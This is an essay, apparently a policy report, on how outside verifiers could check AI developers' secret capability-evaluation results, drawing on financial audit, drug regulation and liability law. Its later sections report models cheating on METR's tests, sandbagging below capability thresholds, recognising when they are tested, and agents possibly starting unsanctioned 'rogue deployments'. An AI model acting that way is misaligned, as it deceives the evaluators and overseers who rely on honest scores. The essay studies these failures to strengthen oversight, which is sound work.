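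The same distinction works for AI. A developer has good reason to keep the tasks in a suite like CoBench private, but a competitor would learn very little from the number of runs, the share of tasks a verifier read or the list of refused requests. A few outside researchers could get access to the tasks under a data use agreement, although each new reader would increase the risk of a leak.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

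Accountants report a level of assurance as well as a verdict. In a full audit, they give reasonable assurance by stating that, in their opinion, the accounts are fair. In a cheaper review, they give limited assurance by stating only that they noticed nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The dates in the last column are their January 2026 estimates.

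| Level | Typical work | Example of a conclusion | What the verifier could still miss | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks with the model and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with samples of logs, internal documents and staff interviews | The verifier reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
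| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access and authority to examine anything | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with hardware that can prove what it ran | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

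The two higher levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible in January, and the dates given for them assume large investments that might not happen. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They guess that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a company that trains such models, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

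For the fictional suite, a verifier at AAL-1 could say only that nothing seemed wrong with the 31%. At AAL-2, the verifier could rerun part of the suite, confirm the figure, and perhaps notice that the developer had picked its most convenient result, but could not rule out seven undeclared runs if the developer was determined to hide them. A verifier at AAL-3 should detect most concealment, but the example conclusion for that level covers only training runs above an agreed size, and running the suite takes far less computing power. Only AAL-4 is meant to reveal small hidden jobs, including those that run a model without training it.

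A financial audit opinion covers a year that has already ended, whereas a developer may change its model the week after a check. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each AI audit finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true.

### A statement about what is missing

METR reported on secret evidence in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers four weeks in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

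The arrangement let METR publish a conclusion that was unflattering to all four companies. METR judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not ones that would be very hard to shut down.

METR stated at the top of the report that companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. This resembles an auditor's use of materiality. Readers learn whether the missing facts would have changed the verdict, but not what they were. But they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. METR acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it had not marked those gaps because its conclusions did not depend on them. A sceptical reader might have wanted those details to check whether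 the conclusions followed.

METR also let any company withdraw without public notice until the company had approved the use of its information. A company that expected to look bad could therefore have been left out of the report, much as unfavourable antidepressant trials were left out of journals. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had made it slower to contest redactions. It also omitted some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment. A second body with access to the unredacted text could confirm the redaction statement. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators. Either could confirm the statement, but a regulator's confirmation would be more convincing.

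### What a public opinion on a secret suite should contain

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI evaluations. Evaluators would report who they were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

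The team scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on these nine points, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The average score per point was 0.86. Thirteen reports gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were selected or paid. Many of the 20 were developers' reports on their own models, and the developers may have thought it obvious how the evaluators were selected and paid. Evaluators' more recent reports on their work with Anthropic and OpenAI give much more detail about access and funding.

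Audit cards describe evaluations in general, so an opinion on a secret score needs some additions from accounting. The following would fit on about two pages without revealing any tasks.

| Item | What the verifier might write about the 31% |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact model version solved 124 of 400 tasks on the first attempt, against a threshold of 200 |
| Verdict and level | One of the four standard opinions, with the level of assurance |
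| Prespecification | The developer deposited its plan before the run; any later changes |
| Work done | The verifier chose 55 tasks at random, read every transcript for them and reran them |
| Size of error | With 95% confidence, the developer mis-scored fewer than 20 of the 400 tasks |
| Other runs | The developer declared one run; which records the verifier used to look for more |
| Refusals | How many requests the developer refused, on what subjects, and whether the refusals affected the verdict |
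| Redactions | Who removed material from the opinion, and whether any of it mattered |
| Independence | Who chose and paid the verifier, and any past work for the developer |
| Meaning of the score | Whether the verifier also judged the suite to be a fair test of research ability |
| Expiry | The changes to the model, its tools or its token budget that would make the opinion out of date |

The verifier should report separately on the score and on what it means, because a single word such as "verified" would not distinguish the two. The contract should also require the developer to publish the opinion, whether or not it is favorable, and allow the verifier to announce each check when it begins. Otherwise, a developer could commission several checks and publish only the most favorable one.

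With the methods available in 2026, an honest verifier would usually have to qualify its opinion on the number of runs. If every opinion carried the same exception, readers would soon skip it. The verifier should therefore state exactly what it could and could not check, for example that it compared the declared run with three months of job records from one of three computing clusters and had no access to the other two.

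## Making false statements costly

If a verifier states in its opinion that it read 55 transcripts when it read only 12, a court can establish that the statement was false. Whether anyone has to pay damages depends on who suffered a loss and what the law lets them claim. Lawyers have argued for a century about when financial auditors must pay.

### Three ways to sue an auditor

An auditor owes its client reasonable care, so a company that loses money through a careless audit can sue for negligence. It is harder for lenders and investors to sue. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern, and supplied 32 copies for Stern to show to others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but the company was insolvent and its managers had falsified the books. A firm called Ultramares lent Stern money after seeing the certificate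 and lost the money.

In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), New York's highest court ruled that Ultramares could sue the accountants for fraud but not for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a single slip would otherwise expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". For negligence claims, New York still requires a close to direct relationship between the auditor and the person suing. Many other states also allow claims from a limited group who the auditor knew would receive the accounts, such as a bank considering a particular loan. Neither rule lets someone who buys shares on the stock market sue the auditor for negligence.

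Congress gave some of those buyers a stronger claim in Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It covers registration statements, which companies file before selling new shares or bonds to the public. If the audited accounts in one contain a material error, buyers of those securities can sue the auditor without proving that it was careless or, usually, that they read the accounts. To avoid liability, the auditor has to prove due diligence, meaning that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts were right.

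Most shareholders buy their shares from other investors, and to win a case against an auditor they generally have to prove securities fraud. The Supreme Court decided in 1976, in a case against the accounting firm Ernst & Ernst, that negligence is not enough. The auditor must have intended to deceive or, as the appeals courts have added, acted recklessly. Since 1995 investors have also had to set out facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness before they can demand the auditor's files, where the evidence would normally be.

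A recent case made such claims somewhat easier. AmTrust, an insurance company, corrected five years of accounts in 2017, and investors alleged that its auditor, BDO, had signed an opinion before finishing the required work and then hidden this. Carlton Fields' *Justices' BDO Denial May Allow for Increased Auditor Liability* explains that an appeals court first threw out the fraud claim against BDO because the investors had not linked the unfinished work to any error in the accounts. In 2024 the court reversed itself, accepting that a false statement about following the PCAOB's auditing standards could by itself matter to investors. The Supreme Court declined to hear BDO's appeal. An auditor who reasonably and honestly believed it had followed the standards still has a defence.

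### Silicon Valley Bank and NMC Health

KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean opinion two weeks before the bank collapsed in March 2023. Investors accused the firm of ignoring warning signs, according to Law360's *KPMG To Pay $224M To Get Out Of SVB Investor Suit*. In November 2026 the two sides announced a $224.5 million settlement. Claims Journal's *Investors Settle With KPMG Over Silicon Valley Bank Collapse* (2026) reports that KPMG stands by its audits and admits no wrongdoing, and that the case continues against other defendants. A judge must approve any class settlement before investors receive the money.

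The liquidators of Evergrande, a failed Chinese property developer, have a much larger claim still open in Hong Kong. They want $8.4 billion from PwC's international body and its affiliates in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Accounting Today's *Evergrande liquidators challenge Hong Kong watchdog in court* (2026). In August 2026 the court refused to let the international body out of the case.

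Large claims often settle for much less. NMC Health, a hospital company listed in London, failed in 2020 after billions of pounds of hidden debt came to light. Its administrators sued its auditor, EY, for more than £2 billion. After a long trial, but before the judge had ruled, the parties settled for £105.5 million, about 5% of the claim (Bubb Humfryes, 2026, *NMC Health v EY*). EY did not admit liability. Investors who had paid for the lawsuit got back £48 million and took a return of £22 million, which left £35.5 million before other costs.

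The settlement also left unanswered two legal questions that the judge might have decided: how well hidden a fraud must be before an auditor can fairly miss it, and how much money a warning would have saved when the people receiving it were in on the fraud. Because most such cases settle, other auditors seldom learn which piece of work fell short, although they do learn how much a claim costs.

### Does liability make auditors careful?

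An auditor who pays for missed errors has a reason to spend more on finding them, and some American evidence suggests that this incentive works. In *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees*, Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) compared audits of companies about to go public, which are covered by Section 11, with later audits of the same companies, which fall under a less strict law. Under Section 11, the accounts were more cautious about profits and the auditors charged more. Companies also change in other ways when they go public, so liability may explain only part of the difference.

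In *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016) found that auditors were more likely to warn that a struggling client might fail if the client came from a state where outsiders could sue auditors more easily. These auditors may have examined clients more carefully. They may also have been protecting themselves by warning about every doubtful client, in which case readers would learn less from each warning.

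Critics of liability worry about this kind of defensive work. An auditor's best defence is usually a file showing that it completed every step in the standards, so it has less reason to follow up anything odd that the standards don't cover. A verifier of a secret suite might read exactly the 55 transcripts its contract required and ignore an engineer's passing remark about an earlier run.

Audit firms can also pay only so much. City AM's *EY's legal provisions balloon 300 per cent as audit battles mount* reports that EY's British firm paid out £48 million on claims in the year to June 2025 and had £184 million set aside for more. The £2 billion NMC claim alone was more than ten times that reserve. Some countries therefore cap what auditors owe. Germany's cap for negligence was €4 million when Wirecard's €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. Liability that low could hardly have deterred a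 firm of EY's size. In 2021 Germany raised the cap to €16 million for listed companies and removed it for gross negligence.

Regulators also hesitate to destroy a large firm because so few remain. The five biggest accounting firms became four when Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors charged it over Enron. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. That same year, KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. The firm paid $456 million, and prosecutors postponed the charges and later dropped them.

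Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, found fewer shareholder lawsuits against auditors, and more dismissals, after Supreme Court rulings that made fraud claims harder to bring.

### Executives who sign and auditors who lose their licence

Lawsuits arrive years after the false statement, and the firm usually pays. Two other penalties fall directly on the people responsible.

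Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and the accounts are fair. They also state that they have told the auditor about serious weaknesses in the company's controls and any fraud by managers. Executives who knowingly certify a false report face up to ten years in prison, or 20 if they do so wilfully. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also reclaim the two executives' bonuses if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts.

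Proving what an executive knew is difficult. Prosecutors first tested the criminal penalty on Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. In the AmTrust case, the appeals court treated the executives' certificates as opinions, and the investors could not sue over them. The certificates probably do more good before they are signed, because an executive who has to sign will often ask subordinates to confirm their own figures in writing.

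The SEC can also stop an auditor from working for listed companies. In May 2024 it accused the American firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, of deliberately ignoring auditing standards in work that went into more than 1,500 filings. According to SEC (2024), they had fabricated audit documents to make it look as though they had done the work. White (2024) reports that the firm and its owner accepted a permanent ban from SEC work and fines of $14 million. The fines come to less than $10,000 per affected filing, so the ban was a much heavier punishment. It also forced clients, including Donald Trump's social media company, to find another auditor.

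The SEC could act against Borgers without waiting for an investor to lose money. Carlton Fields notes that the agency, unlike a private investor, does not have to prove that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money because of it.

### False data in a drug application

Anyone who knowingly lies to a US federal agency commits a crime that carries up to five years in prison. Anne Kirkman Campbell, an Alabama doctor, was sentenced to 57 months for fraud after inventing patients in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek. The FDA may also stop reviewing a company's applications if it finds a pattern of false data, under a 1991 policy introduced while it was dealing with generic drug companies that had bribed its staff and submitted false test results. Reviews resume once the company has shown which of its data are sound.

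The FDA applied this policy in 2009 to an Indian factory owned by Ranbaxy, a maker of generic drugs. In 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, some for false statements, and Ranbaxy paid $500 million. The former employee who had reported the company received almost $49 million of this as a reward.

A 1992 law added debarment, under which a person convicted of a felony connected with a drug's approval may never again work in any capacity for a company that has a drug application. Companies face bans of up to ten years on some applications, but the FDA has used debarment almost entirely against individuals. Each new application must include a statement that the sponsor used no debarred person, so a debarred researcher cannot easily move to another sponsor.

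### A reporting law without fines

The 2007 US law on trial registration generally gives sponsors a year from the end of a trial to post its results. In 2026 an internal FDA analysis found that 29.6% of the trials very probably covered by this rule had no posted results. On 30 March the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily.

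The penalties look severe on paper. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* lists public notices of noncompliance, loss of federal grants, and fines of up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding. A sponsor that does nothing within 30 days of a notice risks up to $10,000 more for each further day, or up to about $3.65 million in a year.

The FDA hardly uses these powers. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* table of formal notices showed no fine against any of the eight. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, when campaigners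 petitioned the FDA to start fining offenders, it refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish the preliminary notices.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, blames companies that suppress bad results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think most lapses come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. They may well be right, but a realistic prospect of a fine would also give a disorganised sponsor a reason to put somebody in charge.

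The FDA has much more leverage over a sponsor that wants a drug approved than over one whose drug has failed. The second sponsor may not need anything else from the agency, so it has little to lose by leaving the results unpublished.

### Who relied on the 31%?

Suppose the fictional developer lied when it reported 31%, and its model had really solved 204 of the 400 tasks, or 51%. To win an ordinary negligence case, a plaintiff would have to show that the developer or its verifier owed them a duty and fell below a standard of care, and that they relied on the score and suffered a measurable loss as a result.

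California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already forbids developers of the most capable models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars the larger developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety policies. The fictional developer used the 31% to apply such a policy, so a false figure would probably break the law. Only the state's attorney general can sue, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A verifier owes a duty to the developer that hired it, but under the rule in Ultramares it would owe little to the public.

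AI verifiers do not yet have a published standard of care, although California has asked working groups to write one. The claim against BDO was possible because BDO had said that it followed published standards, and investors could compare its work with them. Without such standards, a court would have to choose between experts who disagree about, for example, how many tokens a fair test should allow. Narrow factual statements, such as "we ran the suite once", avoid much of this difficulty because they are either true or false. A developer can defend an opinion, such as "our model poses a low risk", by showing that it honestly held it.

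Reliance is even harder to show. Customers buy a model for what it can do, and few would choose one because it had scored badly at AI research. The 31% might have led a government not to act, but governments rarely sue for being misled in this way. The people most at risk if the model speeds up AI research dangerously may never have heard of the score, whereas lenders like Ultramares had read the certificate.

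Investors are the most plausible claimants, since securities law covers false statements by publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta. Accounting fraud usually makes a company look better than it is, so its shares fall when the truth emerges. A developer that understates its model's ability may instead make itself look worse than it is. If the shares rose on news of the true 51%, only investors who had already sold could claim a loss. If the shares fell because the developer had to stop selling the model until it had better safeguards, investors who had bought them would have a loss, but they would also need to prove intent or recklessness using records that the developer keeps secret.

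Private lawsuits are a poor deterrent against a false AI capability result, except perhaps lawsuits by investors in a listed developer. A false result may lead to weaker safeguards that never cause harm, in which case there is no damage to pay for. If the weaker safeguards do contribute to a disaster, the damage could exceed everything the developer and its verifier own, and it would be hard to show that stricter safeguards would have prevented it.

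### What developers do about bad findings

Even without legal liability, a developer might respond to a damaging report because it fears for its reputation or because its staff agree with the criticism. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, tests how often this happens. The team collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

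Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a serious hazard under developers' own safety policies, and 179 of them met the team's criteria for a significant risk. The team then looked for a specific and proportionate public response that the company had explicitly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. It found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of those cases led to binding action.

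The 86% overstates how often companies did nothing, because a developer that fixed a flaw quietly or without crediting the evaluator counts as not responding. Companies have security reasons not to describe some fixes. The findings also concern dangerous behaviour and weak safeguards, so they do not show how a developer would react to proof that it had published a false score. But if companies usually fixed the problems, many would presumably want the credit. Either way, an outsider cannot tell from the public record whether a bad finding has consequences.

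Casper and colleagues want formal rules for responding to findings, fixing the problems and checking the fixes, modelled on those in other industries. The PCAOB has a simple version of this. When its inspectors criticise an audit firm's quality controls, the criticism stays private for 12 months and becomes public if the firm has not dealt with it by then. An AI verifier's contract could include the same term, so that a developer could avoid public criticism by correcting a false score in time.

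### Penalties that don't need a victim

A false score may have no identifiable victim, so the most promising penalties are those that don't require proof of loss.

| Penalty | Who bears it | What it is best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for a false statement | The developer | False facts, such as the number of tasks solved | Authorities may set it too low or never impose it |
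| Executive certification | A named executive | Undeclared runs and withheld records | It is hard to prove what the executive knew |
| Loss of accreditation | The verifier | Careless or dishonest checking | Few other verifiers could take over |
| Insurance | The developer | Continuing pressure to disclose risks | Insurers may refuse to cover the largest ones |

The less likely a lie is to be discovered, the larger the fine needs to be. Suppose the fictional developer gains $200 million by selling its model without the stricter safeguards. If a lie has a 10% chance of discovery, the fine has to exceed $2 billion to make lying unprofitable on average. A verifier that raises the chance to 50% reduces the necessary fine to $400 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would be too small even if discovery were certain, although the developer would also suffer from the bad publicity. Where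 publication is voluntary, a developer can avoid larger fines by publishing no score. Larger fines would therefore work best alongside a duty to report, and the trial-reporting law shows that such a duty needs an agency willing to enforce it.

Executive certification seems well suited to undeclared runs, because the developer's managers can find out about them even if a verifier can't. A senior executive could certify how many times the company ran the suite on any version of the model, and that the verifier received every result. Before signing, a prudent executive would ask each team to confirm its own runs in writing. An engineer who knew about the 53% run would then have to disclose it or sign a false statement. The certificate should cover countable facts, since the AmTrust ruling suggests that broad assurances may count only as opinions.

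Brundage and colleagues would let their auditor of auditors take away a verifier's accreditation, which would punish bad checking more quickly than a lawsuit could. But so few organisations can do this work that banning one would cause the shortage prosecutors feared when they spared KPMG. Suspending the individuals responsible, or making another verifier recheck their work for a year, would be a more credible threat.

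Verifiers also need some protection from lawsuits. A nonprofit evaluator could not survive a claim a tenth the size of the one against EY, and the risk might lead it to refuse the work or say as little as possible. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. The second condition would give verifiers a reason to agree on best practice, which would help create the missing standard of care. But if the agreed practice were too easy to follow, the safe harbour would protect the box-ticking that critics of auditors complain about.

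Insurers could come to rely on the score. An insurer that covers a developer against damage claims has to estimate the risk, so it may ask for evaluation results and base its price on them. In most American states it can cancel a policy that the customer obtained through a materially false statement, so a developer that supplied the false 31% might be uninsured after an accident. But some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly, and to require companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover for AI risks.

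They would also make audits a condition of some government contracts. The False Claims Act could then apply, which makes a contractor that knowingly lies to obtain federal money repay up to three times the government's loss. The government would have to show that the score mattered to its decision to pay, so the contract should name the score. A whistleblower who brings a successful case usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money, as Ranbaxy's former employee did. An engineer who knew about seven undeclared runs would therefore have a strong reason to report them.

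## Where AI evaluations differ from trials and accounts

The case for borrowing from medicine and finance is an argument from analogy. A drug company, a listed company and an AI developer each make a public claim in which they have a stake, and each holds the evidence in private. Regulators and auditors have found ways to check such claims, so a verifier should be able to check an AI developer's claims in much the same ways. The conclusion needs several further premises:

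1. The verifier knows which result the claimant would prefer.
2. The thing under test behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.
3. Experts broadly agree on what the measurement implies for the question people care about.
4. Examining the evidence does not use it up.
5. The thing under test stays the same for long enough that the verdict is still useful.

These five premises hold fairly well for drugs and company accounts, but all of them are doubtful for AI. The borrowed practices rely on different premises, so a failed premise does not undermine every practice.

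### A developer may want two different answers

A drug sponsor wants its trial to show that the drug works, but an AI developer can have reasons to want either a high or a low score. The skills that make a model good at AI research, mainly programming and running experiments, are also skills that customers pay for. The company's sales staff would like high scores on tests of those skills, but a high score on a test of dangerous ability can bring stricter safeguards or a delayed release. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that a developer could train a model to do badly on such tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a simpler temptation to give evaluators one version of a model and customers another.

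Carelessness also helps a developer that wants a low score, because a sloppy test of dangerous ability produces one. In a trial that compares a drug with a placebo, by contrast, missed doses and muddled records usually blur the difference between the groups, which weakens the sponsor's case.

Non-inferiority trials in medicine, where the sponsor only has to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, have the same problem. A badly run trial can make almost any two drugs look alike, so statisticians want evidence that the trial could have detected a difference, such as a placebo group that did clearly worse. A verifier could similarly ask the developer to test a stronger model, or a few human engineers, on the same suite. If they also score about 31%, the test is probably at fault.

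Drug companies and other businesses also have mixed motives. A drug company wants its trial to find large benefits and few side effects, and a business may want to show high profits to investors and low ones to the tax office. These conflicting wishes can help a verifier, who can compare what the company tells each audience. If the fictional developer advertises a model that runs experiments unaided for a week, it should have to explain why the model solved only 31% of its research tasks.

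Gujarat is the closest precedent, because plant owners there also wanted low readings. The FDA's practice of resolving doubtful cases against the sponsor still applies, but here that means resolving them towards a higher score.

### Models can react to the test

Patients who know they are getting a new drug may report feeling better, so where possible, researchers don't tell patients or doctors who is getting it. An AI model can react to being tested in more ways. It may recognise the test, find a way to score well without doing the task, or perform worse than it could.

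METR ran into the scoring problem in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

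| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Evaluators must decide how to count cheating attempts, much as drug reviewers must decide how to count patients who drop out, but in drug trials the choice rarely changes the answer by a factor of more than 20. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

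METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared gave no sign of capabilities far beyond those of existing models. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

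METR could see this cheating, but deliberate underperformance may leave less evidence. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) points out that rules increasingly use capability thresholds to trigger scrutiny, so a model that hid its ability could score below them and avoid it. It lists warning signs such as correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and test scores well below the model's performance on real work. Apollo Research (2026) is concerned about "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. Krywko reports that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised who was questioning them, but newer ones no longer do.

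Better behaviour is therefore hard to interpret. METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had caught it and shared the details. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

Auditors have always had to check people who react to being checked, so they sometimes count cash without notice. Bucknall and colleagues recall that some Volkswagen cars also behaved differently when tested. The cars' software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other clues to recognise an official emissions test, and weakened the pollution controls at all other times. Researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. An AI developer would not need software to recognise a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

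Sampling a model's ordinary work is the equivalent of a road test. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need samples from times when the model does not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. His objection is a good reason to keep the tests, but a verifier with both test results and samples of ordinary work could also check whether the model behaves differently in the two.

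The auditor's unannounced check therefore carries over well. Recomputing the score, as the FDA does, helps only if the verifier also reads the transcripts.

### What a score on small tasks stands for

Accountants have agreed rules for calculating profit, and medical researchers can count deaths and heart attacks, but nobody has an accepted way to infer from a model's score on small tasks what it could do for a frontier laboratory's research. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, asks whether 90% on a test is excellent or merely good. An international network of government institutes completed its first guide to best practice in AI evaluation only in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

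A capability score most resembles a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in measure like the one the FDA accepted for aducanumab. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that in some areas of medicine regulators now approve most or all new drugs on surrogates such as tumour growth or, for diabetes, blood sugar. Surrogates give results years before enough deaths have occurred to measure a drug's effect on survival.

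Surrogate measures can also be badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors commonly gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, so they would have seemed successful in a trial that measured only heartbeats.

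To validate a surrogate marker, researchers collect trials that measured both the marker and the outcome, and check whether the treatments that changed the marker most also helped patients most. AI developers cannot yet validate a surrogate for the full automation of research this way, because they have no past cases to compare.

A high score on an automatically graded suite may overstate a model's research ability. Software can grade a task automatically only if the answer is easy to check, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents did best on that kind of work. They completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were significantly weaker where they needed strategic judgement. A low score can also mislead, by understating how useful a model is to staff who can easily tell which attempts succeeded, since they can run it thousands of times and keep the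 few good results.

A defender of the analogy can point out that accelerated approval is provisional until the sponsor confirms the drug's benefit. A developer could likewise treat its score as provisional and compare it, months later, with measured changes in the speed of its own research. The weak point is the follow-up. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later sponsors had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

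Financial audit offers a more modest and safer precedent. An auditor can confirm a profit without judging what the number means, and a verifier can do the same for a count of 124 solved tasks.

### Secret tests wear out

An auditor can reread a ledger without changing it, but exposure can spoil a test task. A verifier might leak the tasks, and an outside evaluator who sends them to a model over a network may reveal them to the model's developer. Some developers promise not to keep such data, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators may have no way to confirm this. The makers of the reasoning test ARC-AGI gave OpenAI's o3 only a "semi-private" set of problems and held back their fully private one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

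A developer that owns the suite can gradually make its scores unreliable even if nothing leaks to outsiders. Suppose the solutions to another 40 of the 400 tasks enter the training data before each new release, and models always solve those tasks. If the models' real ability stays at 31%, the score rises to 38% after one release, 45% after two and 52% after three. The last model passes the 50% threshold without being any better at research. A false alarm is safer than false reassurance, but when a later model passes the threshold through real skill, the developer can blame the solutions in the training data, and a verifier may struggle to prove otherwise.

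The risk that verifiers will leak secrets is the easier problem to address. Accounting firms hold the private records of competing companies, and FDA reviewers see trade secrets from across the drug industry. Both have worked under duties of confidentiality for decades, and the same duties would suit AI verifiers.

Neither drug regulation nor financial audit offers much help with test questions becoming less useful as they are reused. School examination boards are a better model, because they retire questions after use, keep a stock of new ones, and may repeat a few to compare one year's candidates with the next. A suite like CoBench could work this way, since a developer's engineers keep running into new problems that could be turned into questions.

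### Models change between checks

Unlike an approved drug, whose molecule stays the same, an AI product may change within weeks. Carpenter and Ezell consider deciding what counts as a new model an unsolved problem, because further training or different software around the model can change what it can do. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue for ongoing evaluation instead of occasional tests. METR reached a similar view about misaligned AI after its first risk report on four companies. It wrote that periodic assessments of a whole company looked much more promising than an assessment of one model at its public release. By the release date, the developer's staff may have been using the model for months.

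But companies also change every day, and auditors handle this by examining the whole business each year, with lighter reviews each quarter. In this respect, auditing is a better precedent for AI evaluations than the approval of a single product.

Drug regulation still offers a useful way to handle changes between full checks. A manufacturer that changes how it makes an approved drug rarely has to repeat the large trials and may need only a small bioequivalence study, the kind that Synapse Labs ran for generics. Similarly, after an update to the fictional model, a verifier could choose 100 of the 400 tasks at random and demand a full run if the model solved more than 40 of them. This rule would miss a rise in the model's real score from 31% to 50% less than 3% of the time, and if the score had stayed at 31%, it would trigger an unnecessary full run less than 3% of the time.

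### A test that anyone can repeat

The one large difference that favours AI evaluations is that they can be rerun. A drug trial cannot repeat a patient's illness, and an auditor cannot repeat a financial year, but repeating the fictional suite takes only 500 chip-hours.

A fresh run avoids part of the problem that completeness tests address. Even if the developer published only the lowest of eight scores, the verifier's own run would be unlikely to score as low.

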